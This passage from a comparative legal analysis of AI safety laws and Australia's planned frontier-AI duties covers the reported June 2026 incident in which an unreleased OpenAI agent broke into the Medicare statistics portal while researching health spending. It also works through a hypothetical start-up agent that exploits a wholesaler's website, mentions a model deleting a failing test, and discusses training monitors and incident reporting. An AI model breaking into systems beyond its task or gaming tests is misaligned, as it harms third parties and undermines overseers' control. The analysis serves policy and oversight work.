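A system's risk class depends on the effects of its "disruption or termination". A minimal-risk system could stop with hardly any effect on its users. If a medium-risk system failed, it could make users less efficient or cause them moral harm or material damage. If a high-risk system failed, it could cause an emergency, endanger lives, or seriously harm defence, the economy or infrastructure. The system's owner or possessor chooses the class.

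This test measures how much people depend on a system, not how much harm it can do while it works. If the Toronto company's assistant went down for a day, its Kazakh users would get less done, so it would probably be medium-risk. An official could stretch "disruption" to cover a malfunction, but an agent that breaks into a network while completing its task hasn't stopped working. Its skill at finding security holes doesn't affect its classification.

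A system's risk class matters less in Kazakhstan than in Vietnam because the main safety duties apply to all owners and holders of AI systems. Under Articles 15 and 18, they must identify a system's risks, assess them (including under foreseeable misuse), take measures against them, and update this work at least once a year. They must also protect the system from unauthorised access and failures. These articles don't limit the duties to systems that the public can use, so a company in Almaty would have the same duties for a model that only its own researchers ran. No article specifies whether the duties apply to developers abroad.

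High-risk systems need fuller documentation. If they are also critical infrastructure or produce official state data, they must meet the information security requirements for state systems. Khamidullina, writing for the legal publisher Chambers, also describes a mandatory audit, but the law seems narrower. Article 19 requires an audit only when an owner applies to add a system to a government list of "trusted" high-risk systems.

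### Kazakhstan's autonomy classes

The classification by autonomy has three levels:

- In a low-autonomy system, the software offers recommendations, forecasts or options, and a person always makes the final choice and acts on it.
- In a medium-autonomy system, the software makes decisions itself, but a person can correct or cancel them.
- In a high-autonomy system, the software makes decisions that no person can correct or cancel, because the design excludes it completely or it is technically impossible.

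Kazakhstan's AI law is the only enacted law in this comparison with a general category based on how independently a system acts. It currently attaches no duty to the low and medium levels of autonomy. Its single sentence on high autonomy leaves the rules on creating and operating such systems to other Kazakh laws, so the AI law itself requires no extra assessment, report or licence for them.

A bill presented to the lower house on 3 March 2025 would have banned systems that make decisions without human oversight, according to Fergana News' *Kazakhstan to Restrict Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Tengrinews' *Kazakhstan to ban creation of fully autonomous AI* quotes a version that would have banned systems that ignore pre-set parameters and that their owners can't control. The final law replaced the ban with the reference to other laws. When the law took effect, the digital ministry said the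 classes extended to "fully autonomous solutions", in a statement quoted in Tengrinews' *New law comes into force in Kazakhstan*.

An official could still argue that part of the ban survives in Article 8, which requires owners and users to keep continuous control over a system at every stage of its life. It is hard to control a system if nobody can correct its decisions. The owner could reply that being able to switch off the whole system is enough, even if each decision is final. The drafting history seems to favour the owner, because the legislature removed an explicit ban from the draft.

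Most commercial agents would fall below the high level of autonomy. If the Toronto company's assistant proposes code and waits for a person to run it, it has low autonomy. If it runs the code itself but the user can stop it and restore the old files, it has medium autonomy. The law classifies whole systems, so one irreversible action, such as deleting a file that has no backup, doesn't mean that correction is "completely excluded". A developer worried about future rules for the high level could probably avoid them by adding a stop button.

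The levels also describe what a system is designed for. An agent that exceeds its permissions would presumably stay at the level its designers intended, even though it acted more independently than they planned. The law lets the owner choose the risk class but doesn't specify who decides the level of autonomy. Lawyers writing for Chambers warn of an "autonomy trap" for marketplaces and other platforms that recommend content or goods. These systems are hard to classify because a recommender selects what millions of people see without anyone reviewing each choice, but an engineer can change the software the next day.

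Kazakhstan bans seven functions, whatever a system's autonomy. They include manipulating people into harmful decisions, exploiting vulnerable people, most social scoring, and detecting emotions without consent. The last is creating and distributing results that Kazakh law prohibits, and the law defines a "result" to include actions as well as information. Read literally, this could ban almost any general-purpose assistant, because a user who tries hard enough can get it to produce something illegal. A court would presumably want evidence that the owner built the system for that purpose or ignored a known risk. An owner who identifies such a risk must act immediately, shutting the system down if necessary.

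Vietnam's list affects autonomous systems more in practice than Kazakhstan's classes do, although Vietnam has no general category for them. If a company removes the human approver from a system on Vietnam's list, it may have to undergo a conformity assessment and periodic inspections. In Kazakhstan, the same change moves the system up a class but adds no duty under the AI law.

### Taiwan's unfinished sorting

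Taiwan's AI Basic Act directs ministries to develop a risk classification but itself imposes few duties on companies. The Toronto company would have to read the ministries' rules as well as the Act to learn whether its assistant carries safety duties. Those rules could matter more than the Act, as the decree and the prime minister's list do in Vietnam. A general-purpose assistant is also hard for ministries to classify because it doesn't fall within any one ministry's field.

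## Australia's planned duties for frontier developers, and other countries still deciding

Unlike Taiwan, which has passed an AI law but not finished its risk classes, Australia has no AI law yet. On 10 November 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese set out six safety and security duties for companies that develop frontier AI, and promised a regulator to enforce them. The duties aren't binding yet. The government plans to bring a bill to parliament in 2027, according to a Reuters report cited in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), but EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) notes that the government has not set a date.

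### How Australia returned to binding rules

In 2024 the Australian government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings and for general-purpose models. It dropped them in 2025 (Region, 2026) and released a National AI Plan that December instead. In its April 2026 response to a Senate committee's report on AI, the government said it still intended to build on existing laws.

The first sign of a change came in a September consultation on national standards for AI companies and data centres, which proposed safety arrangements for frontier models and a duty to report "rogue AI" incidents. The journalist cmwlsn (2026), in *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws*, was pleasantly surprised, because experts had long asked for such arrangements and the government had hardly mentioned them. OpenAI had told the government about the June break-in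 only days before the consultation, so officials had probably drafted at least some of the proposals without knowing about the break-in.

The government also commissioned a rapid review of how it handled the incident. The prime minister's department ran the review with the cyber security coordinator, the Office of AI, the Australian Signals Directorate, the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal. On 10 November ministers published its 18 recommendations and accepted all of them. They withheld the full report, which Albanese suggested was for national security reasons. The department has since published its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*.

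Accepting the recommendations did not change the law. Under several of them, officials would only "consider" or "explore" something, and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the recommendations create no reporting duty and set no start date. The six duties are firmer because Albanese said the government will legislate for them. They will be part of the national AI standards that the government consulted on in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

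### The six duties

The right-hand column lists what a bill would still have to settle for each duty.

| Planned duty | Open question |
|---|---|
| Maintain security controls through all stages of development and deployment | Do the controls have to keep attackers out, the model in, or both? |
| Identify and manage serious risks from its models | What makes a risk serious? |
| Allow independent evaluation of its models | Does it happen before release, and what follows from a bad result? |
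| Notify the government rapidly of incidents | Which incidents, within how many hours? |
| Maintain and publish safety and security frameworks | Can the regulator reject a weak one? |
| Respond to updated standards and rules | Who may update them, and with how much notice? |

The first duty would start earlier than most duties in other countries. Japan's outline places its duties on providers of AI services, and a Vietnamese provider chooses a risk tier only just before releasing a system. The Australian plan covers "all stages", so it should apply to models still in training. According to OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the unauthorised access happened during internal training and evaluation, so a duty that began at release would have come too late.

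"Security controls" could mean controls that stop thieves from copying the model's weights, or controls that stop the model from reaching systems it shouldn't. A company could spend heavily on the first kind and do little about the second. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, gave an example of the second kind to a parliamentary inquiry in October. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports him saying that the company had added monitoring that lets staff stop a training run if the model uses the internet in a way it isn't supposed to.

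Officials say the AI Safety Institute, in the industry department, would carry out the independent evaluations. The new regulator would enforce the results and could impose "significant penalties" on a company that breached its obligations, refused to let outsiders test its models or failed to report. The government has not said how large the penalties would be. Separating testing from enforcement seems sensible, because a company may be franker with a tester who can't fine it. But the institute needs people skilled at finding out what a frontier model can do, and they are scarce and expensive. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, wants the government to set capability requirements for these testers. The government's record of recruiting AI experts is not encouraging. According to Region, it spent almost $200,000 looking for experts for an AI advisory body,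 then scrapped the body a few months after announcing it.

The sixth duty would let the rules change with the technology without a new act each time. It could also move most of the important decisions out of parliament. If the act only required companies to follow "the standards", a company would have to read the standards to find out what it had to do, just as companies have to read the decree in South Korea and the prime minister's list in Vietnam.

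### Who is at the frontier?

The Australian government describes frontier AI companies as the developers of the most technologically advanced models. The Protective Security Policy Framework's *Policy Advisory*, which tells government bodies how to prepare for attacks, similarly defines frontier AI as "the most advanced, cutting-edge AI models available". Neither definition includes a compute figure or a capability test, and the government has not said who would decide whether a company qualifies.

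OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would plainly be covered, and Upstage, which trained Solar Open 2 with less than a hundredth of the compute in South Korea's threshold, presumably would not. The Toronto company is a harder case. Its model used only about a fifth of the training compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, a model from July 2025. Whether it counts as one of the most advanced depends on whether officials think of the frontier as three companies or twenty.

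South Korea's test also uses "most advanced", but as one of three conditions, so the vagueness of the phrase mostly helps developers. In the Australian plan it is the only condition announced so far, so its vagueness could help either developers or the regulator. The regulator could apply it to only a few companies or to any company with a capable chatbot.

Ranking a model against its rivals also doesn't measure how dangerous it is. GLM-5.3 can write working exploits, but it trails the best closed models on cyber tasks, so on a strict reading it isn't one of the most advanced models available. The law's wording could therefore exclude it, which would be odd given that a break-in prompted the law.

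The plan refers to frontier *companies*, which may be its most important choice. If a company qualifies because of its best model, the duties could then cover everything it trains, including small models and unreleased experiments. The regulator wouldn't need to measure each model, and there would be no dispute over whether a research model had been "provided" to anyone. The drawback is that two companies could release identical small models, and only the one that also had a frontier model would owe any duties. A specialist firm that trained a modest model to be very good only at hacking might owe none. The drafters could instead limit the duties to a frontier company's frontier models, but then somebody would have to rank the models.

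A compute threshold is one way a bill could make the definition precise. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the Toronto company would know before it began training whether its model was covered, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro would be left out. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover some fairly ordinary models.

Designation fits the government's wording better, since deciding what is "most advanced" takes judgement. The minister or the regulator could name companies on the AI Safety Institute's advice. But the institute's best evidence would come from evaluations, which companies don't have to allow until they are covered. South Korea's harm condition is circular in much the same way. Australia could avoid the problem by requiring every developer above a low compute threshold to submit to testing, then using the results to decide which of them have the other five duties. Nothing the Australian government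 has published rules this out.

The plan's reach is also uncertain. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) describes standards for all frontier companies operating in Australia, while EconoTimes describes duties for companies seeking to operate there. The second version sounds more like a condition that companies would have to meet before their first sale. Barring a company from the market is a strong sanction if it wants Australian customers, but a much weaker one if it publishes its weights online and has no staff, sales or servers in the country, since Australians can still download the model.

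### An event as a trigger

The PM&C review's third recommendation is that ministers consider making AI safety reports compulsory, with a deadline. The reports would cover "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents", among other things. Misaligned behaviour goes against what the developer or user intended, as when a model told to fix a program deletes the test that the program was failing. An agentic cyber incident occurs when an AI agent gets into or damages a computer system.

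Reporting duties elsewhere depend on harm or the danger of harm. South Korea's draft notice requires that a risk has been realised or public safety has suffered, and Vietnam's law refers to significant damage. Under the Australian recommendation, a model's behaviour could be enough to create a duty even if it harmed nobody. This trigger requires no estimate of training compute and no benchmark, so a small model that left its test environment would be as reportable as a large one.

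That advantage depends on who has to report, which the recommendation doesn't specify. The list of six duties assigns notification to frontier companies. If the two were combined, only frontier developers would have to report misaligned behaviour, so a small developer whose agent escaped still wouldn't have to report it. To get the full benefit of an event trigger, the bill would have to apply the reporting duty to every developer, or perhaps to everyone who runs an agent, and limit the other five duties to frontier developers.

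Misaligned behaviour is also very common. If a company's agents carry out a million tasks a day and depart from their instructions in one of every 10,000, that company alone would file 100 reports a day, or 36,500 a year. Nearly all would describe something like the deleted test, and an official reading them could easily miss the one about a government server. The bill will need a way to filter these reports. It might require immediate notice only when a model exceeds its permissions or affects somebody outside the company, and let developers report the rest as statistics every few months.

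The fourth recommendation asks the government to explore ways of supporting timely reports of near misses as well as incidents. Reports of near misses are useful because near misses are more common than disasters, and the same fault often causes both. But near misses are even harder to define than incidents. If a monitor blocks an agent's request to open a forbidden web page, few people would call that a near miss, because the safeguard worked as planned, but they might if the monitor had been switched on only the day before.

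A "time-bound" reporting duty needs a defined starting point. According to the Guardian, as cited by Bot Mutiny, OpenAI learned of the June incident in August and told the government in mid-September. If Australia had copied Vietnam's rule, which requires a report within 72 hours of confirming an incident, it would probably have heard in August. A deadline could not have prevented the delay from June to August, because OpenAI did not yet know about the incident. A deadline that runs from discovery also gives a careless company a small incentive not to look, so the reporting duty works only if the duty on security controls includes monitoring what models do during training.

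The bill should also specify where developers must send notifications. OpenAI's notice was a five-paragraph email to a public inbox, and the review found both the method and the timing of the disclosure inadequate. The review also criticised the government. Officials had well-tested procedures for malicious attacks, but these were not designed to recognise an incident that no attacker had planned. Because nobody was sure how new the incident was, its wider consequences did not get early attention across government. If a regulator starts receiving rapid notifications, it will need staff who can tell which ones matter.

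Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents. That removes one likely opponent of the duty, though OpenAI could still object to the 24-hour deadline.

### Protecting disclosure and punishing failure

Companies report incidents more readily if the reports can't be used against them. The fourth recommendation therefore suggests protections for AI developers and others who disclose incidents, "analogous to existing Limited Use protections". The existing protections, in Australia's cyber security laws, restrict what other agencies may do with information a company gives the Australian Signals Directorate or the cyber security coordinator about an attack. They don't make the company immune, since a regulator can still investigate with its own powers.

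By contrast, the eighth recommendation is that the Attorney-General's Department consider criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance" and a separate "failure to prevent" offence. A company could commit the offence if it was responsible for developing an AI model, the model engaged in harmful conduct, and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm.

This description contains no size threshold and doesn't mention the frontier, so the offence would cover more developers than the six duties, but only after damage had been done. For example, a hospital in Perth might tell an agent to tidy its files, and the agent might delete patient records. If a five-person start-up had trained the underlying model, a prosecutor could ask what the start-up had done to prevent this, and would not need to show how much compute it had used.

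Australia already has an offence of this kind for bribery. Since September 2024, a company has been liable if someone working for it bribes a foreign official for its benefit, unless the company can prove that it had adequate procedures to prevent that. An AI version could also put the burden of proof on the company. A decent argument for this is that the developer holds the training logs and test results. The argument against is that people have a reasonable idea of what adequate anti-bribery procedures look like, whereas even leading laboratories disagree about how to stop a model from misbehaving. Published standards would help, because a company that followed them could point to them as its reasonable steps.

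The phrase "responsible for developing" will be hard to apply to open-weight models. If a firm downloads a model, removes its safeguards and sells it to the hospital, both the firm and the original developer could count as responsible for developing it. The offence, as described, would not cover the hospital, even if the hospital had given the agent permission to delete anything.

Ministers want to rule out ignorance as a defence. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". The AI researcher Toby Walsh wants the people who run AI companies to be criminally liable, because the companies are so rich that it is "almost impossible to fine them enough". The offence proposed in the review would apply to the company rather than the people who run it.

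The fourth and eighth recommendations can work together if the protection covers the report but not the conduct it describes. But a lawyer advising a company when an incident happens will think about the criminal offence first. If the protections are narrow, companies may send late and carefully worded notices, much like the one criticised in the review.

### The parliamentary committee's advice

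Both houses of parliament set up a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August 2026, before anyone in the government knew of the break-in (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026, *From patchwork to playbook*). On 12 October the committee wrote to Albanese with early advice, asking for independent experts to be placed inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. Someone who works there every day might notice a training run going wrong, which an outside evaluator invited in before a launch would not see. But a resident expert depends on the company for access and may come to share its view of which problems are worth reporting.

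The letter also proposed that security agencies get early access to new models as a condition of letting companies train them in Australia. This is a different kind of trigger because it depends on where the computers are, which officials can easily check. The government also controls the land, power and permission to build that companies want. But a company can avoid the condition by training in another country. The rapid review recommends a softer version of the same idea, in which the government keeps encouraging frontier companies to bring research, training and safety work to Australia to maximise its leverage over them.

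The committee delivered its final report before its 30 November deadline, with more than 40 recommendations. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*, published on 24 November, lists among them an AI safety regulator and a permanent parliamentary committee to monitor AI. Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute* reports that the committee kept the idea of conditions on companies that train advanced models in Australia, and that it supported building more data centres and reserving some of their capacity for domestic use. These aims conflict slightly, since every condition makes Australia a less attractive place to train models. The government has yet to respond to the recommendations.

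### Brazil, the United Kingdom, Canada, India and Singapore

Brazil's Senate approved bill 2338/2023 in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, which had not voted on it by the end of 2025. If the Chamber amends the text, the bill returns to the Senate. The Senate's text combines a list of high-risk uses with separate rules for general-purpose systems. The developer of such a system would assess it before release, partly to find out whether it poses systemic risk, which the bill defines as possible harmful effects with a significant impact on fundamental rights. If it does, the developer would have to test the system, reduce the foreseeable risks and document those it can't remove. These duties therefore depend on expected harm, and the developer makes the first judgement. The EU's law also uses the term "systemic risk" but backs it with a compute threshold, which the Brazilian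 bill lacks, so a Brazilian regulator would have less basis for disputing a developer's conclusion that its model was harmless.

The British government promised in the King's Speech of July 2024 to place requirements on developers of "the most powerful" AI models. Like Australia's test, this one would depend on capability or rank, and neither government gave a numerical threshold. More than two years later, the UK still lacks the main powers such a law would need. Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report published on 18 November, identifies ten gaps, including the lack of a statutory right of access to models, mandatory incident reporting, controls on training and internal use, and a power to stop a model. It lists safeguards for "irreversible release" separately, which suggests that one trigger won't be enough, because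 a law that filled every gap would have to cover models in training, models about to be published and models that had just caused an incident. Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), from September, also calls for legislation but starts from people's rights. It argues that existing law doesn't target the companies that create AI systems, and that those companies can pass liability on to weaker businesses that use the systems.

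The government of Canada, where the Toronto company is based, introduced an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in 2022 as part of a larger bill. The act would have applied to "high-impact" systems, which later regulations would define. In 2023 the minister proposed defining them by a list of uses, such as hiring and health care, and adding duties for general-purpose systems. The bill lapsed when parliament was prorogued in January 2025, and Evan Solomon, the AI minister appointed that year, said that Canada would put less emphasis on regulation. A voluntary code from 2023 for advanced generative systems remained. Companies that sign it make more commitments if their systems are open to the public. The Toronto company could therefore have safety duties in South Korea because of its training compute, but none under a general AI statute in Canada.

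In March 2024, India's IT ministry told platforms to get the government's permission before offering "under-tested" or unreliable AI models to Indian users. Nearly every model is unreliable at something, so the advisory could have covered the whole industry. The ministry withdrew the permission requirement within two weeks. India's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 advise against a separate AI law for now. They rely on existing statutes and voluntary measures, and recommend a national database of AI incidents and a risk classification suited to Indian conditions. They set no test for which models carry safety duties. If India later made reporting to the database compulsory, an incident would trigger a duty to report even without a legal definition of a frontier model.

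Singapore's media and technology regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, published a voluntary framework for agentic AI in January 2026. It covers any organisation that deploys agents, whether it builds or buys them. How much care the framework recommends depends on whether the agent can reach sensitive data or outside systems, whether it can change things or only read them, whether its actions can be undone, and how independently it works. It recommends that organisations limit an agent's permissions, give it a traceable identity, and require a person's approval before risky or irreversible steps. An agent built on a small open-weight model would get the same scrutiny as one built on a frontier model if both could delete the same files. Because the framework is written mainly for businesses that deploy agents, it offers much less guidance on what a developer should do while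 training a model.

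## Whether any of these laws covers an agent that breaks into a computer system

Autonomous exploitation is when an AI agent uses a security weakness to enter a computer system without anyone having told it to. No law in force in the countries described so far is triggered by this. Whether a law covers such a break-in therefore depends on other facts, such as how much compute went into the model, who could use it and what job it was doing. The June 2026 break-in at Australia's Medicare statistics portal and a hypothetical case about a start-up show how much those facts matter.

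### What happened at the Medicare portal

OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending. The agent first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency, and failed. It then broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which Services Australia runs. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) dates the break-in to around 4 to 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia (18 June UTC). Its timeline draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November.

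The agent ran on a model that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI says the access happened "during internal training and evaluation", and Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that the model lacked the safeguards of the company's public products. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) calls it a prototype. OpenAI has not published the model's training compute.

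The damage seems to have been smaller than headlines about a breach of the healthcare system made it sound. OpenAI told Services Australia that, without an account or password, the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file. The company found no evidence that the model had seen patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted data or kept its access. OpenAI was reporting on its own model, but the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, also described the direct implications as minor. According to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), an Associated Press report, the information taken has since become public.

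Nobody noticed the Medicare incident for 55 days. After the Hugging Face break-in in July, OpenAI reviewed billions of training and evaluation runs, and its security team had documented the incident by 12 August. The company took another 29 days to tell Australia. It says it wanted to finish investigating and then give the agencies a detailed account, but accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

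OpenAI sent its email at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September to an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Services Australia checked that inbox once a day and found the message almost 36 hours later. Its staff confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the national cyber security coordinator only heard nine days after the email. OpenAI was responsible for 84 of the roughly 93 days it took for news of the break-in to reach the prime minister's office, and the government was responsible for the other nine.

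### If the portal had been in South Korea

South Korea's heaviest safety duties are in Article 32 of the AI Basic Act, and it is doubtful that they apply to an unreleased model that OpenAI ran abroad. The Act covers foreign conduct that affects Korean users or the Korean market. An intrusion into a government server doesn't obviously affect either, though an official could argue that it affects the people who rely on the portal. OpenAI counts as a developer because it provides ChatGPT in Korea, but it is unclear whether its duties cover unreleased models.

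Even if the Act could apply to the model, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether it met the three conditions. Its training compute is secret, and a prototype partway through training may not yet have passed 10^26 FLOP. The break-in is some evidence that the model meets the harm condition, since a model that can enter one government server can probably enter others. But OpenAI didn't discover the break-in until August, so in June it could have said in good faith that it knew of no such incident.

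The high-impact test is easier to apply. The break-in falls outside the ten fields, even though the portal belonged to a health agency, because the agent was gathering figures about health spending for an internal exercise. It wasn't providing health care or deciding who was entitled to it.

If Article 32 applied, its duties would be well suited to an agent that breaks into a computer system, because they cover both training and release and include monitoring for incidents.

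The reporting rule is less certain. The guidelines and the draft notice call for a first report to the Ministry of Science and ICT within 24 hours of becoming aware of an incident. If OpenAI became aware on 12 August, its first report would have been due on 13 August, its account of the initial response on 20 August and its final report on 28 August, all before it wrote to Australia. But neither text was binding that month, and reading program files on a statistics server may not count as an incident under the draft, which requires harm to someone's life, body or rights, or serious harm to public safety.

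Kim Sung-won's bill would let the government designate dangerous models, but it would have done little in June. OpenAI had not told anyone outside the company about the prototype, and the government can't designate a model it doesn't know about. After the disclosure, officials could have designated the prototype or its successors under the bill.

Kim Hyun's bill fits this case much better. Its duties on permissions and outside connections would suit an agent that goes looking for data on government websites. But OpenAI may not count as an "operator", because it was testing its own agent and not providing it to anyone, so it could make the same argument as Kang's bank. Unless the definition changes, the bill might cover every office assistant sold in South Korea but not a prototype that its developer is still testing.

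### If the portal had been in China or Japan

Of the laws here, China's Interim Measures most clearly don't cover OpenAI's prototype, because they exempt generative AI that isn't offered to the public in mainland China, and the prototype wasn't offered to the public anywhere. Filing under the Measures would have helped little anyway, because the standard used for filing has no test for breaking into computers. China's rules on phone agents cover different products, and its safety framework is only guidance.

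Japan's Act, by contrast, probably covers OpenAI but requires almost nothing of it. OpenAI offers its products in Japanese, and the Act covers anyone who uses AI in their business, even if they haven't released the model. A lawyer could still argue that a test conducted in the United States is not an activity directed at Japan.

The Act contains no duty to confine an agent during training and no deadline for reporting an intrusion. Once officials knew about the intrusion, they could have asked OpenAI for an explanation. But their main power to investigate depends on an infringement of people's rights, and OpenAI might have replied that nobody had used the model wrongfully and that no person's data was involved.

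The amendments outlined in November 2026 would add a duty to report serious harm. The outline covers unexpected behaviour by AI as well as deliberate misuse, so its drafters seem to have considered cases like this one. But the duty would apply only if the behaviour threatened to seriously disrupt society and people used the service in Japan to a certain degree. On a plain reading, a prototype with no outside users doesn't meet the second condition. An official could try to count the use of OpenAI's other products, but that would work only if the final bill attached its duties to companies rather than services. Even a covered company might not have to report a break-in that did so little damage.

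### If the portal had been in Vietnam or Kazakhstan

The incident rule in Article 12 of Vietnam's law might cover an agent that breaks into a computer system. It requires companies to fix the system urgently and notify the authorities, and it applies to developers whatever the system's risk tier. The tiers themselves don't cover an unreleased model, because it hasn't been assigned one.

The first difficulty is whether the activity took place in Vietnam, since the law applies to foreign organisations involved in AI activities there. OpenAI's engineers and computers were elsewhere, and only the server the agent broke into would have been in Vietnam. A government lawyer could argue that the activity took place in Vietnam because the agent did its work on that server. OpenAI could answer that the National Assembly removed a reference to effects in Vietnam from an earlier draft of the law.

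The second question is whether this was a serious incident, since the agent did little damage. But the decree has a special 72-hour deadline for "loss of control", which is a good description of an agent entering a system its developer never sent it to. If OpenAI confirmed the incident on 12 August, its first report would have been due by 15 August and its report on the remedy by 30 August.

A Kazakh company running this prototype would have had to meet the law's main safety duties, which don't exempt unreleased models. Article 8 would also have required continuous control over the system at every stage of its life, and an intrusion that went unnoticed for eight weeks suggests that such control was lacking. The ban on systems that produce illegal results could also apply.

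No article settles whether the law binds an owner abroad. If it doesn't, none of this helps when the owner is abroad. The owner's risk duties also don't include reporting to the state.

### Under Australia's own plan

If Australia's six planned duties had been in force in June, they would have covered OpenAI. The company is at the frontier and operates in Australia. The Straits Times reports that it is involved in building a very large data centre on the edge of Sydney. The duties are to apply at all stages of development, so the prototype's status wouldn't matter. Its training compute wouldn't matter either.

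It is a little less clear which duty OpenAI would have broken, because the plan doesn't specify whether security controls must stop a model from getting out. The duty to identify and manage serious risks seems to apply either way, though the company could dispute whether a risk it had not yet seen was serious.

According to ABC News, the standards would require companies to notify the government rapidly of incidents such as "misaligned behavior" that conflicts with the developer's intentions. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) quotes OpenAI's Jason Kwon telling the parliamentary inquiry that the models had accessed websites "in ways they were not directed to". His statement comes close to admitting the kind of incident that would require notification.

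The table gives the answers for the real case. "Clear" means the law's text, or Australia's announced plan, settles the point. "Arguable" means a lawyer could defend either answer. "Unknown" means a necessary fact or provision is missing.

| Law or plan | Reaches an unreleased model run abroad? | Trigger met? | Duty about what the agent did? | Report required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, Article 32 | Arguable | Unknown, because the compute is secret | Yes, if covered (clear) | Arguable: 24 hours, to the science ministry |
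| South Korea, high-impact AI | Arguable | No (clear) | No (clear) | No (clear) |
| Kim Sung-won's bill | Unknown | No, until the state designates the model (clear) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Kim Hyun's bill | Arguable | Yes, it is an agent (clear) | Yes, if covered (clear) | Unknown |
| China, Interim Measures | No (clear) | No (clear) | No (clear) | No (clear) |
| Japan, Act in force | Arguable, probably yes | Yes, there is no threshold (clear) | No, only to cooperate (clear) | No (clear) |
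| Japan, outlined bill | Arguable, probably no | Arguable | Yes, if covered (arguable) | Arguable; no published deadline |
| Vietnam, incident rule | Arguable | Arguable | Yes, if covered (clear) | Arguable: 72 hours, to the authorities |
| Kazakhstan | Unknown | Yes, it covers all owners (clear) | Yes, if covered (clear) | Unknown |
| Australia, planned duties | Yes (clear) | Yes (clear) | Arguable, probably yes | Yes, to the government (clear); deadline unknown |

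### A start-up's agent built on an open-weight model

Suppose a five-person start-up sells an agent for office errands to anyone who signs up online. The agent runs on an open-weight model trained with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly the compute used to train Kimi K2. A pharmacist asks it to find the cheapest supplier of bandages. While comparing prices, the agent finds a flaw in a wholesaler's website and uses it to get the discounts the wholesaler has privately agreed with other shops. The pharmacist wanted a price list and does not know how the agent got this one.

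This example assumes that the start-up, the pharmacist and the wholesaler are all in the country whose law applies, so the question of whether that law applies abroad doesn't arise.

In South Korea, Article 32 does not apply, because the model took only 3% of the compute that the decree requires and the start-up could not plausibly make up the difference by fine-tuning. Finding bandages isn't one of the ten fields either. The start-up therefore has no safety duty, though it has to tell users that they are dealing with AI. Kim Hyun's bill would require it to set the agent's permissions and manage the security risks of using the agent on other people's websites. The start-up would clearly count as an "operator" because it provides the agent to customers. The duty to manage security risks is more useful here than the duty to set permissions, because a permission such as "may read public web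 pages" wouldn't by itself have stopped the agent from using the flaw.

Kim Sung-won's bill could cover the underlying model if an official designated it. A leak of bandage discounts probably wouldn't give the official a reason to pick this model out of hundreds.

China's Interim Measures now apply, because the agent is open to the public. The start-up would be wise to register it, or to file if it has altered the model, but the filing standard still doesn't test for break-ins. Article 14 of the Measures requires providers to report illegal content, and to act against and report users who exploit the service for illegal activities. The pharmacist did nothing illegal, and a break-in isn't content in the ordinary sense, though the stolen price list might be. So even if the start-up registers or files, the Measures still mostly don't cover the break-in that harmed the wholesaler.

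Japan's Act covers the start-up but again calls only for cooperation. The outlined amendments would probably exempt the start-up because it builds on someone else's model. If the company that published the weights offers no service in Japan, the amendments may put duties on neither company. The model might also not meet the capability condition, depending on how the government measures capability.

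Vietnam's law clearly applies, since the start-up has put a system into service there. The agent is not on the prime minister's list, so it belongs in the medium or low tier, where nobody has to test whether it can break into websites. The incident rule still covers it. It is doubtful that leaked discounts amount to significant damage, but "loss of control" fits as well as it did for OpenAI, and a careful start-up would report within 72 hours. In Kazakhstan, the owner's risk duties apply in full regardless of the company's size.

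Australia's six planned duties, by contrast, would not apply to the start-up, because it is not a frontier company on any sensible reading. The proposed "failure to prevent" offence might not apply either, because the start-up only built a product around someone else's model.

| Question | OpenAI's prototype | The start-up's agent |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea, Article 32: trigger met? | Unknown | No (clear) |
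| Kim Hyun's bill: reaches the company? | Arguable | Yes (clear) |
| China: reaches the company? | No (clear) | Yes (clear) |
| China: report required? | No (clear) | Arguable |
| Japan, outlined bill: reaches the company? | Arguable, because the model is unreleased | Arguable, because the start-up builds on another company's model |
| Vietnam: reaches the company? | Arguable | Yes (clear) |
| Kazakhstan: reaches the company? | Unknown | Yes (clear) |
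| Australia: trigger met? | Yes (clear) | No (clear) |

A start-up would also struggle to find out that anything had happened. OpenAI learned of the Medicare break-in only by searching its old runs, and it says that reviewing its agents' activity costs more than $500,000 a day, according to Bot Mutiny. A five-person start-up could not afford that. If it keeps no detailed logs, the wholesaler may notice the break-in first and may mistake it for an ordinary attack.

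### Why computer-crime law may not fill the gap

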